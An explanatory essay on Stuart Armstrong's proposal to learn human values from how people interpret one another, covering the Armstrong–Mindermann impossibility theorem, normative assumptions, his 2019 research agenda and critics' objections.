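# Stuart Armstrong's proposal to learn human values from the way humans interpret one another

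## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want, so that nobody has to write its goal by hand. Observing what people do is not enough to infer their preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is consistent with any preferences unless the observer assumes something about how preferences turn into actions. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later argued that people must already share the missing assumptions, because they often interpret one another and agree far more than they would by chance. An AI system that had the same assumptions could learn what people value.

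### Reading preferences off actions

The standard technique for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL does the reverse, inferring a reward function from behaviour. Economists have a counterpart called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that both rest on the assumption that people act to maximise their expected reward given their beliefs. This assumption works well on some problems. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved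 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Outside such narrow tasks, people make systematic mistakes. Most IRL work treats error as noise, assuming that the person usually picks the better action and occasionally slips at random. Random slips average out with enough data, but systematic mistakes do not. If a chess player falls into the same trap every week, an observer who assumes all mistakes are random will eventually conclude that the player likes falling into it.

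An observer has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already made this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, where he argued that the usual picture of human error gives no guidance on separating the "good" part of a decision from the "bad" part. Better psychology helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think that no realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be free of error, since a complete one would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science.

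### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann reduce the problem to three objects. A policy, π, specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function, R, represents the agent's preferences. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, bias and confusion. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

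They also assume that the observer knows π perfectly, which no real observer could. The observer then has nothing left to learn by watching, because π already contains the result of any experiment someone might propose.

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. This follows from the meaning of "can produce".

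The problem is more general than the proof's silly planner might suggest, as a small example shows. Suppose a person drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. With two situations and two drinks, there are four possible policies. If each reward function scores each drink at each time as either 0 or 1, there are sixteen reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion. For every reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the observed policy of coffee then tea. This is true whether the person wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening or the reverse. An observer who starts with no view about which planners are more likely can therefore learn the entire policy without learning anything about the person's preferences.

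Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with probabilities. The probability of a behaviour given some preferences is undefined until we specify how likely each planner is. They regard this as an example of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

Three of the compatible pairs matter for what follows because they are so easy to write down. They are degenerate, meaning that each reproduces the behaviour perfectly without sensibly describing what the agent wants.

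| Planner | Score of each drink the person chose | Score of the other drink | How the planner chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Coffee, then tea |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Coffee, then tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and returns the observed policy | Coffee, then tea |

The predictions agree in every situation. The pairs lead to different results only when an AI acts on one of the reward functions. An AI that maximises the second one will serve tea in the morning, since 0 is higher than −1, and coffee in the evening, which scores 0 out of 2 by the first reward function. An AI with the third has no reason to serve anything in particular. Even the first is unsafe, because the greedy pair implies that this person never makes a mistake. If the evening tea is a habit that the person would gladly drop,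 the AI will keep serving it.

Researchers in IRL had long known of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. For instance, adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best. Others disappear once the observer has watched a rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity described in Theorem 1 can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

Knowing the agent's program does not help much either. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then changes to a second button, and changes again each time the switch is pressed. Even when the whole program is known, the switch could be an override, like coercive brain surgery on someone who still wants to press the first button. It could release the machine from an obligation that had kept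 it from the second button. Or it could change which button the machine likes. Each interpretation implies a different reward function, but the program is the same in all three.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a theorem that limits how well an AI can hedge by choosing a course of action that does tolerably well whatever the person turns out to want. They studied a machine whose observed rewards may be distorted in any way, which leaves it as ignorant as the observer in Theorem 1.

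Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the reward the best possible policy would get under the true reward function. The theorem is that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Under the reward function with the widest gap between the best attainable total, M, and the worst, m, an AI whose policy earns g has a regret of M − g. Negating every score makes the worst policy the best, so the AI's regret becomes g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

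With the two drinks, the largest possible regret is 2. An AI that makes a fixed choice about each drink can be wrong about both and incur the full 2. If it tosses a coin for each drink instead, its expected regret is at most 1, which is half the maximum and, by the theorem, the lowest limit it can guarantee.

The regret theorem is a worst-case result that assumes no reward function has been ruled out. It doesn't give the probability of the worst case, and an observer who can rule out some preferences in advance may do better. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one referee pointed out that the theorem had already appeared in work by Everitt and colleagues, and urged Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their other result, about simplicity.

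### Why simple explanations do not help

Many theories can fit the same data, and scientists choose among them with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. One would expect it to rule out strange planners too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object, and reach two results.

The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs (Proposition 7). The proof starts from the shortest program that generates any compatible pair. A few more lines of code apply that pair's planner to its reward function, which produces π. A few more define a planner that returns π for every input and set the reward function to zero, which gives the indifferent pair. The extended program is longer than the original by only a small constant, c, and the same is true for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

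Proposition 8 is the more troubling of the two, because it also applies to the sensible answer. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Giving −R to −p then produces p(R), the observed policy, because the two minus signs cancel. Every pair (p, R) therefore has a counterpart (−p, −R) with the same behaviour and opposite preferences, and the lengths of their programs differ by at most c. If somebody found the true account of what a person values and where that person goes wrong, a program of almost the same length would describe someone who hates those things and is systematically bad at avoiding them.

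Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language, because program length depends on the language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and everything else takes pages. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the manipulations above (negating a pair, running a planner, wrapping up a policy) never lengthen a program by more than c, and reasonable if c seems intuitively low. Nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable in general, but this requirement is easy to meet because ordinary languages express a minus sign or a search for the largest number very briefly.

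A larger gap is that Proposition 7 puts the degenerate pairs near the bottom of the complexity scale without showing that the sensible pair is any higher. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their case is mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify human bias in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to say by how much, for whom, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They grant that this shows only that the pair is complex, not that it contains information beyond what is in the policy π. To argue that it does, they point out that people disagree, within cultures and between them, over which choices are rational, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would thus carry information about whose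 judgement it reflects. Finally, they note that thinkers have searched for a very long time for a simple rule that leads from behaviour to preferences and have not found one, which they consider indicative but not proof.

According to the NeurIPS reviews, the referee who wanted more weight on simplicity also thought the submitted version relied on this claim without justifying it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the referee.

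Other definitions of simplicity do not obviously do better. When the paper's appendix adds running time to the measure, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two pairs also count as simple if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code. Rohin Shah, who introduced the forum version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that the simplicity penalties in everyday machine learning would fail in the same way.

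### The information that behaviour lacks

Armstrong later argued more briefly that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's behaviour, even their complete policy. Deducing those preferences and biases from behaviour therefore requires information from another source.

His worked example, in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, is a chocolate auction of a kind in which bidders do best by naming their true valuation. Just before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, at random. One bidder offers €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate the bids are €40 and €20. The announcer describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour". At least six accounts of this bidder fit every bid:

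| Chocolate the bidder prefers | Other things the bidder enjoys | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Naming a price close to a number just heard | None |
| Milk | Nothing else | Drifts towards numbers just heard |
| Dark | Naming a price close to a number just heard | Swayed by the words "sweet" and "sour" |
| Dark | Nothing else | Both of these biases |
| Dark | Naming such a price, and chocolate with a pleasant description | None |
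| Dark | Chocolate with a pleasant description | Drifts towards numbers just heard |

Picking one of the six accounts takes log₂ 6 bits of information, or roughly two and a half, which the bids do not provide. A better experiment may not provide them either. Suppose the bidder can choose the number that the announcer reads out. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices should ask for 0 and get the chocolate cheaply, while someone who knows about the bias and wants to be rid of it should ask for the price they meant to bid anyway. If the bidder does the second, the account without biases can still be kept by adding one more odd pleasure to the list. Armstrong replies that this addition looks desperate only to someone who already assumes that people want money, pursue it fairly efficiently, and regard a random number as irrelevant to the value of chocolate. Those assumptions are true of people,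 but an AI cannot learn them from the bids alone.

The restatement is easier to understand than the original but proves nothing more. Theorem 1 already shows that a pair determines the policy, but more than one pair can produce the same policy. In a toy auction, the sensible pair needs a few extra bits of description. How much more it needs beyond that example is still a conjecture.

Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about the planner, the reward function or both that favours some planner-reward pairs over others and that no observation could establish. Every working IRL system contains one, usually that people are rational apart from some noise, and what the system can learn depends on which one it uses. For example, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences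 of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what is good, such as a viewer trying film genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, the observer can work out which option is best, but they prove that no method can reliably recover how much each option is worth. Those values can be recovered from how often the viewer chooses each option, up to a fixed normalisation, if the observer instead assumes that the choices settle into noisy rationality of a known form.

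People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they tend to agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude at the end of the paper that people must rely on shared priors that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. In an appendix about a hand of poker, they suggest looking for some of the missing information inside the algorithm that produces the behaviour, but they leave open what the shared priors are and how a machine might acquire them.

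## The proposal: give the AI the assumptions that humans share

In *Poker example*, Armstrong uses a scenario devised by Xavier O'Rourke to show that the problem of inferring preferences also arises with ordinary people. Alice is playing the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, which would give him a straight flush. Bob has played the hand very confidently and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she must call or fold.

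Alice can see seven cards, which leaves 990 pairs that Bob might hold. Only one of them beats her, so she could conclude that she is almost certain to win. Or she could take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has that pair. She could also want either the money or Bob, who she thinks will be more receptive to her later in the evening if she lets him win.

| | Alice expects to win the hand | Alice expects to lose the hand |
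|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Alice wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, she may want money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose. An observer who knew whether she expected to win could work out her preference, but couldn't do so from the call alone.

Armstrong warns that watching Alice for longer, including how she responds when Bob flirts and what she tells her closest friends, may not be enough to show what she wants. She might mainly want money but still accept Bob as a consolation prize, or she might want Bob and have played hard for money all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her is unreliable too, since people have strong motives to mislead each other about both poker and attraction.

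Armstrong grants in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that enough observation would usually settle what Alice wants. Suppose she behaves in every situation like someone who wants money. The theorem still implies that an agent who wants Bob could act identically in all of those situations. Alice's behaviour can't rule this agent out, but people dismiss it because it doesn't fit their model of a human being, and their models are very similar.

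Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could extract the normative assumptions that people already use and build them into the AI, rather than having to derive the right ones from first principles.

In the discussion below the post, Armstrong argues that extracting the assumptions is more useful than extracting people's values directly, because an AI with the assumptions could work out anybody's values, whereas one person's values do not reveal anyone else's. He accepts that the assumptions are no easier to extract. He also thinks that they are part of the definition of human values. In his view, there are no "human values" in the world for an AI to measure, but there are facts about how people model each other's values.

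### What people agree about

Armstrong gives three everyday examples in *Humans interpreting humans*, from February 2019. If a man goes red, shouts at you and hits you, he is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A friend who shares an intimate secret probably trusts you. People make these judgements without brain scans, and nearly everyone would accept them, usually including the person they are about.

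People also tend to agree about which influences on a decision are mistakes. *Three anchorings* compares three things that can change what buyers will pay for chocolate: a random number they have just heard, the vendor's rudeness, and the taste. Armstrong had not run the experiment, but he predicts that almost everyone would call the number's effect a bias and the taste's effect a preference. He expects more disagreement about the vendor's rudeness, because it doesn't alter the chocolate but may be a fair reason to spend less.

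Consistency alone cannot explain these verdicts. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that nobody is shocked by a person who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because everyone accepts that the time of day matters. He describes rationality as "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". To call someone irrational, an observer needs some logic and a view about which details should make no difference.

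Armstrong suggests that this view comes from the stories people tell about themselves, in which a few complex emotions such as shame and joy matter a great deal and small isolated urges are only quirks. A random number heard in a quiet classroom does not fit into such a story. A vendor's insult fits better, and if the buyer knows that the exchange will be broadcast, Armstrong considers it perfectly rational for the insult to affect the price. A reader of the post added that the same kind of judgement is needed for the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone steadily poorer. Economists often use it to demonstrate irrationality, but a person who enjoyed the trades would be paying for entertainment.

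### Empathy and prediction

People who first hear the impossibility result often object that they infer what others want all the time, and that these inferences lead to good predictions. Armstrong replies in *Is my result wrong* with a rough model of how people do this. In this model, each person has an empathy module, E, that estimates someone's preferences from a record of their behaviour, and a prediction module, P, that uses the estimate to predict what they will do next.

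Let H, J and K be three people. Write h_K for the history of K's behaviour in typical circumstances, and ȟ_K for K's internal history, which includes deliberations that only K can observe. E_H is the empathy module in H's head, and likewise for J and K. Armstrong's claim is that

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K).

The left half of the formula means that two onlookers who watch K will reach similar conclusions about what K wants. The right half means that K will reach a similar conclusion by looking inward. If the right half is true, H can learn roughly what is in K's own mental models just by watching K.

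Armstrong thinks the three terms match because natural selection gave different people much the same machinery for assessing one another, and each person reuses the machinery of self-assessment on everyone else. He offers this as an interpretation and cites no measurement of how closely the terms match. When a reader objected that people overrate their skill at guessing what others want, Armstrong agreed, but replied that humans still have "far, far, more agreement than random agents would". Random agents would agree only by chance, though, and two people can easily agree more often than that while disagreeing about a great deal that matters.

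Good predictions do not prove that E detects a fact about K. Suppose an observer judges that Alice wants money and predicts that she will fold if she glimpses the winning pair in Bob's hand. She glimpses it and folds. A second observer with both modules reversed, like the sign-flipped pairs in the proof, would think that Alice wants to lose money and is reliably bad at it, and would also predict the fold. Her fold confirms each observer's combination of E and P equally well, so it cannot show which E is right. Human E and P also evolved together, so we would expect P to predict well from E's estimates.

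The reversed observer still seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, attributes this impression to the mental machinery humans already have. "Thor is angry" is an easy explanation of a thunderstorm for a brain already equipped to recognise anger, even though an angry god is far more complex than electromagnetism. In the same way, the usual human account of Alice is simple only for someone with a human empathy module. An AI without one might find it simpler to treat everybody as fully rational, and its predictions might be just as good.

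### Telling a bias from a taste

In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong turns the agreement between people into a normative assumption, β. Under β, for any two humans G and H, G's models of H's preferences and rationality are "informative of H's preferences and rationality".

β requires only that G's opinion of H be informative. G doesn't have to be right about H, and β doesn't specify how much weight G's opinion deserves. It allows an AI to move its estimate of H towards what other people think of H, which behaviour alone gives it no reason to do.

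Armstrong's test case is another sale of chocolate. H, a simplified human, watches a film scene and then names a price for a chocolate bar. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character eats the bar and H learns whether it contains nuts. H offers £1 after seeing £0.01 or a bar without nuts, and £3 after seeing £100 or a bar with nuts. H behaves the same way in both versions, yet most people would say that the wheel biases H and that H likes nuts.

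Armstrong justifies the distinction by specifying what happens inside H. The film and the question about price go to two components, a modeller and an assessor. The modeller selects the key variables and sends them to the assessor, which returns a price, and H then names that price. After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth. The wheel still affects the price because the assessor has also received the film. After the eating scene, the modeller sends both the question and the information about nuts.

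Armstrong then adds a different normative assumption, α: if the modeller does not pass on a variable, that variable is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. Under α, the wheel's effect on H is a bias, while the effect of the nuts is probably a preference. A second agent, H′, names the same prices as H but has the opposite wiring.

| | H | H′ |
|---|---|---|
| What the modeller passes on after the wheel scene | The question | The question and the number |
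| What the modeller passes on after the eating scene | The question and whether there are nuts | The question |
| Effect of the number, under α | Bias | Preference |
| Effect of the nuts, under α | Preference | Bias |

Armstrong accepts all four verdicts, including that H′ values paying prices close to a number on a wheel and that nuts bias its judgment, but he denies that H′ is human.

To apply α, an AI has to look inside the agent and identify the modeller. It doesn't need anyone else's opinion, and it can assess H′ as readily as H. An AI applying β needs other humans instead of access to the agent's internals, and it learns nothing about H′. Anyone who watched H′ and interpreted it as a person would conclude that it liked nuts, which is wrong under α. α and β agree about H only because H works the way people expect other people to work.

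Armstrong says he calls H human because his own model of what a human would prefer was correct for H and incorrect for H′. This is nearly circular, because if a human is whatever human models fit, β is true by definition. β is a substantive claim only if "human" is defined independently, such as by membership of the species, and then some actual people might resemble H′ in some respects.

Looking inside an agent also takes interpretation, as Armstrong shows by returning to poker in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*. He writes Alice as a program that estimates her chance of winning as

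P_win = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂.

Here h₁ is her chance against a random hand, h₂ is an estimate based on Bob's manner, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. The program calls if P_win is above 0.5 and folds otherwise, so in this hand it calls when a is 1 and folds when a is 0. If a programmer reverses the comparison, so that the program calls only when P_win is below 0.5, it folds when a is 1 and calls when a is 0. Two programs that both fold in this hand can therefore have opposite goals, and we can tell them apart by reading their code.

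That conclusion depends on h₂ being what its label suggests. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence is a sign of weak cards, and the same line of code means something different. Armstrong would trust the label more if h₂ were a learning component that corrected itself in the right direction whenever Bob showed his hand. An AI examining a human brain would have to check each component in this way before naming it.

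### How an assumption enters learning

An AI that learns by updating probabilities starts with a prior, which is its initial degree of belief in each planner-reward pair, and revises those beliefs after each observation. If two pairs predict the same behaviour, each observed action changes their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A normative assumption changes that ratio. Designers can build the assumption into the prior or add an extra update that applies when the AI makes certain observations. Armstrong treats the two methods as equivalent in principle, though one may be practical to compute when the other is not.

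For example, suppose an AI gives even odds to two explanations of H's prices, that the wheel biases H or that H enjoys naming a price near a number on the screen. The odds stay even however many prices H names. Then a bystander remarks that the wheel threw H off. If the designers have built in β, and have decided that bystanders are four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds of bias rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The designers could have reached the same figure by setting the initial odds at 4 to 1, had they known what the bystander would say.

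The figure of four is made up for this example, but the designers of a real system would find it hard to choose a much better one. To measure how often bystanders are right about preferences, they would already need to know some preferences, which would require another normative assumption.

Armstrong's early example of such an assumption is that expressions of regret are accurate. Somebody has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone. These words alone fit any preference, since the person may just like saying them. If the AI makes the assumption, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

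It is still possible that the person is anti-rational, and wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie every time. Further observations can count against this odd explanation. If the person also goes to some trouble to get the sword, the AI can keep the explanation only by supposing that the person is good at getting things but always fails at lying. That planner takes longer to describe than the one in the ordinary explanation, and the difference grows with each new variant of the experiment. Occam's razor can't identify anyone's preferences on its own, but it becomes useful once the AI has a normative assumption. It helps less when the assumption needs exceptions. For example, people thank a beloved relative for presents they don't want, and a full account of when to believe them would be long.

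Regret is one of several candidates, along with candid statements and the stories people tell about themselves. On 17 July 2018, in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong argued that these are all ways to learn about the internal models people use to judge situations. People usually have only a fragment of a model in mind, such as "he's being silly", and they soon forget it. Regret is especially useful because it shows a difference between what someone's model predicted and what happened.

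An assumption that picks out human values need not be as complex as those values. Armstrong illustrates this with a short program that scans an agent's source code for three things: a component that scores histories, a component that turns those scores into actions, and a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by running the second on the first. If the program finds all three, it returns the scoring component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns a reward of zero everywhere. The program can be much shorter than the reward function it returns, because the detail comes from the agent's code.

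No scanner could do this for every possible program, and this one would return zero for a human brain. Armstrong hopes for a version that works for humans, even if it gives nonsense for everything else. He has shown that a simple assumption can identify complex values in some agents, but nobody has yet produced one that does so for people. β would likewise be simple because the detail would come from the interpreters' minds.

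Programmers already rely on shared interpretation, often without noticing. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong describes a team that builds a clickbait detector by collecting examples, training a neural network and adjusting it until the results look decent. To recognise an example, the programmers must judge that people will click on an article but would not really want to read it. They make both judgements with their own empathy and prediction modules. Armstrong argues that this process puts the programmers' normative assumptions into the system, though it may feel like debugging. He does not object, provided they know they are doing it and other people would judge the articles the same way.

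### The 2019 research agenda

On 17 June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that combined these ideas into a plan. The aim is to construct a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes on a single scale, from one person's preferences at one time. He gave the plan at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas that would be very useful to other approaches.

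In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Armstrong divides the work into two parts. An AI must first identify a person's partial preferences, which are judgements that one outcome is better than another, made within the person's own mental model of a situation. For instance, someone planning a trip to the cinema may picture going with and without a friend and prefer to bring the friend. The model contains almost nothing else about the world, so the preference is weak evidence of what this person would want in other circumstances.

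Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because both choices and statements can mislead. When people knowingly lie, as they do in court and in politics, what they say differs from what they are modelling. An AI could bring out partial preferences by asking hypothetical questions, which have to be brief because a long interrogation could create new preferences.

The AI would then group similar partial preferences, generalise them to situations the person has not considered, weight them by intensity and add them up. Armstrong expects that most conflicts will allow a compromise; for example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they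 wrongly believe it would make them happy and respected, the AI would keep their desires for happiness and respect but steer the would-be dater away from the date.

Armstrong says in the interview that people tend to have strong opinions about how to combine preferences, but he considers finding them more important, because that step determines what human preferences are made of. Finding them also rests on its own normative assumption, closer to α than to β, that the judgements in a person's mental models are that person's preferences. Other people's interpretations of someone are then one way to find those judgements, alongside choices, statements and brain scans. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that a definition of preferences independent of all these methods would help researchers recognise when a particular method had stopped working. He also admits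 there that reading mental models directly from the brain mostly belongs, for now, with "science fiction superpowers". Until that changes, the agenda has to rely on what people say and do, and on how other people interpret it.

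## Objections and Armstrong's replies

### Does the problem only move back a step?

An AI that relies on how people interpret one another must first learn how they do it, and interpretation is itself a kind of behaviour. Suppose Carol watches Dan shout and says that he is angry. To learn Carol's method from this remark, the AI must know whether she is trying to describe Dan accurately and how good she is at it. Those are questions about her preferences and her rationality, and by the theorem nobody can separate the two just by watching her.

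In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, one reader argued that people's procedures for inferring preferences are just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves, so Armstrong's advice to extract the procedures was misleading. Another reader noted that the data an AI used to learn about human mistakes would probably be part of the human policy, and the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

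Armstrong conceded that extracting people's assumptions is "no easier" than extracting their partial preferences, but he thinks both can be done because the theorem is about an observer who knows only the policy. Someone who reads the code, as with Alice's poker program, has more information.

This avoids the theorem as stated, but Armstrong still needs a normative assumption. His example of a machine with two buttons has three sensible interpretations even when the whole program is known. When another reader later asked whether simulating every particle in a brain would settle what its owner wants, Armstrong said it would not, because preferences are an interpretation of a system. He does think access to the brain makes the job easier. A researcher who can label a brain region a pleasure centre probably needs to supply less extra information than one who can only observe behaviour.

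Armstrong's extra assumption is that the judgements in a person's mental models are that person's preferences. The first reader replied that somebody must still decide which models are the person's own. When Carol thinks about Dan, her brain presumably holds a small model of Dan, including his judgements about what is better or worse. If Dan wants to hit someone, a scanner that collected every such judgement would attribute that wish to Carol. The reader also asked how far reflexes express values, and predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not do this kind of work now or in ten years.

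Asked about reflexes, Armstrong replied that they do not express values, but that people's attitudes towards their own reflexes do. He admitted he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience, but was fairly sure it could establish something narrower, such as whether people are truthful when they call the effect of a random number on their bids a bias. He gave no rule for separating Carol's judgements from those of her mental model of Dan.

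Designers can end the regress by declaring that certain components are the person's models. But they have to do this before they can extract anything. Armstrong had presented extraction as a way to avoid working out the right assumptions in the abstract, and designers would still have to work out at least one. The reader who raised this objection nonetheless called Armstrong's proposal the approach to value learning that they were most optimistic about.

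### What if other people are wrong?

A woman's friends may all believe she wants a promotion when, given a free month to think, she would realise she wants to leave her job. An AI that defined her values by what her friends believe would help keep her there. The same reader said they would reject any AI design that acted on values merely because people's current models implied them, since those people might have bad information or incoherent philosophy.

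Armstrong asked what it would mean for her to "actually have" other values. The reader roughly defined her values as those an observer would attribute to her after a lot of time and information, but admitted that an observer who is still reflecting can't use this definition. Someone else suggested extracting the interpretive method from a human brain and running it for much longer than a person could, so that it might eventually correct the wrong answers people give now. That would work if the method's mistakes come from haste, but if they come from prejudice, a longer run could just make the prejudice more elaborate.

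Armstrong's main reply is that other people's opinions are only a method for finding a person's partial preferences, which make up her values. Partial preferences include very general ones, such as wanting everyone to live happy and worthwhile lives, and meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. He shares the reader's fear that an AI could lock in people's passing wishes and block moral improvement, and he relies on the general preferences and meta-preferences to prevent this. He is very reluctant to delete a partial preference, even when a meta-preference would normally overrule it. He would keep it at a very low weight, because "there's no telling" where a habit of discarding preferences would end.

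Armstrong holds that preferences are not facts, and in *Dehumanisation errors* (September 2020) he has an imaginary critic ask how anyone can then "fail" at interpreting others. He answers that people interpret each other similarly enough to form a rough universal standard, which also tends to match how they interpret themselves, and that an error is a departure from this standard. His example of an error is that people often see a rival group as acting together, free of internal disagreement and explicitly evil. It comes from the discussion of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a post about people's habit of seeing motives where there are none.

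A standard based on agreement has trouble with mistakes that most people share. In the earlier example, one bystander's remark that the wheel threw H off raised the odds of a bias to 4 to 1. If ten bystanders say it and the AI treats them as independent witnesses, the odds rise to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. If all ten are repeating the same stereotype, the odds should still be 4 to 1, because the other nine remarks add no evidence. Armstrong thinks people agree because they share the same evolved machinery. If so, they are also likely to share the mistakes it produces.

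So the objection holds against β, the assumption that people's models of each other are informative, whenever an AI uses β without checking for shared error. It is much weaker against the version based on partial preferences. If most of a society misreads a minority, an AI using that version would start from what members of the minority think about their own situations. But for now it would have to learn this mostly from speech, behaviour and other people's opinions.

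### Is "wanting" harder to learn than "doorknob"?

Armstrong maintains that without an empathy module people could not work out each other's motives. A commenter on the anthropomorphisation post, steve2152, doubted that the module was necessary. The commenter argued that people learn the word "doorknob" without special machinery, by hearing it in ten situations and attaching it to what those situations have in common, and that they could learn "motivation" the same way. Aliens given ten clear examples of human motivation and a great deal of unlabelled video of people might form a concept that matches the human one except in borderline cases. The aliens would need to divide the world into roughly the same categories as people do, but their own motives could be quite different. The commenter added that a prison guard who has lost all empathy for a prisoner can still tell that the prisoner is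 trying to escape.

Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are interpretations that observers put on agents. The commenter answered with the example of a new factory worker who shadows a colleague. The colleague sometimes announces that the big machine is "flooping" and whacks it. A flooping machine usually makes a particular noise, has a loose belt and has a gear out of place. After enough days the worker more or less knows what flooping is, without a definition. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" and "wants to braid their hair" in the same way, and eventually "wants". On this view, the theorem only shows that there is no best way to model people as agents pursuing a reward function, a model that never fitted them.

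A reader of *Is my result wrong* made a similar point about computers. Someone who simulated a computer down to its particles would never need to mention files, and could adapt Armstrong's argument to "prove" that computers have none. But files are still a useful approximate description of what a computer contains, and values may describe a person in the same way.

Armstrong gave his fullest answer in August 2019, to a forum user called Veedrac. Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner-reward pair from its sign-flipped version, but thought it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who is reliably bad at pursuing bad ones. Armstrong replied that an observer who says a person has certain preferences is taking a stance towards that person, not stating a fact about them. It feels like a fact because humans instinctively take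 the same stance.

Armstrong takes the word "stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance towards something treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This is a good way to predict a program that plays Go. An observer who takes Armstrong's preference stance also separates a thing's goals from its rationality, but accepts that it may be bad at pursuing those goals. Armstrong grants that Dennett can accommodate a lot of irrationality in practice, so the important difference is their purpose. Observers take the preference stance to learn what someone wants in order to satisfy it, rather than to predict behaviour, as with the intentional stance. They can check predictions against what happens next, but accurate predictions can't confirm that they have correctly identified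 what the person wants.

Armstrong says that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational. But it would be wrong in the ordinary sense of "rational", because it would be misapplying the word. Armstrong can reply that the ordinary sense is a human one, which the AI has no reason to adopt until people give it some examples.

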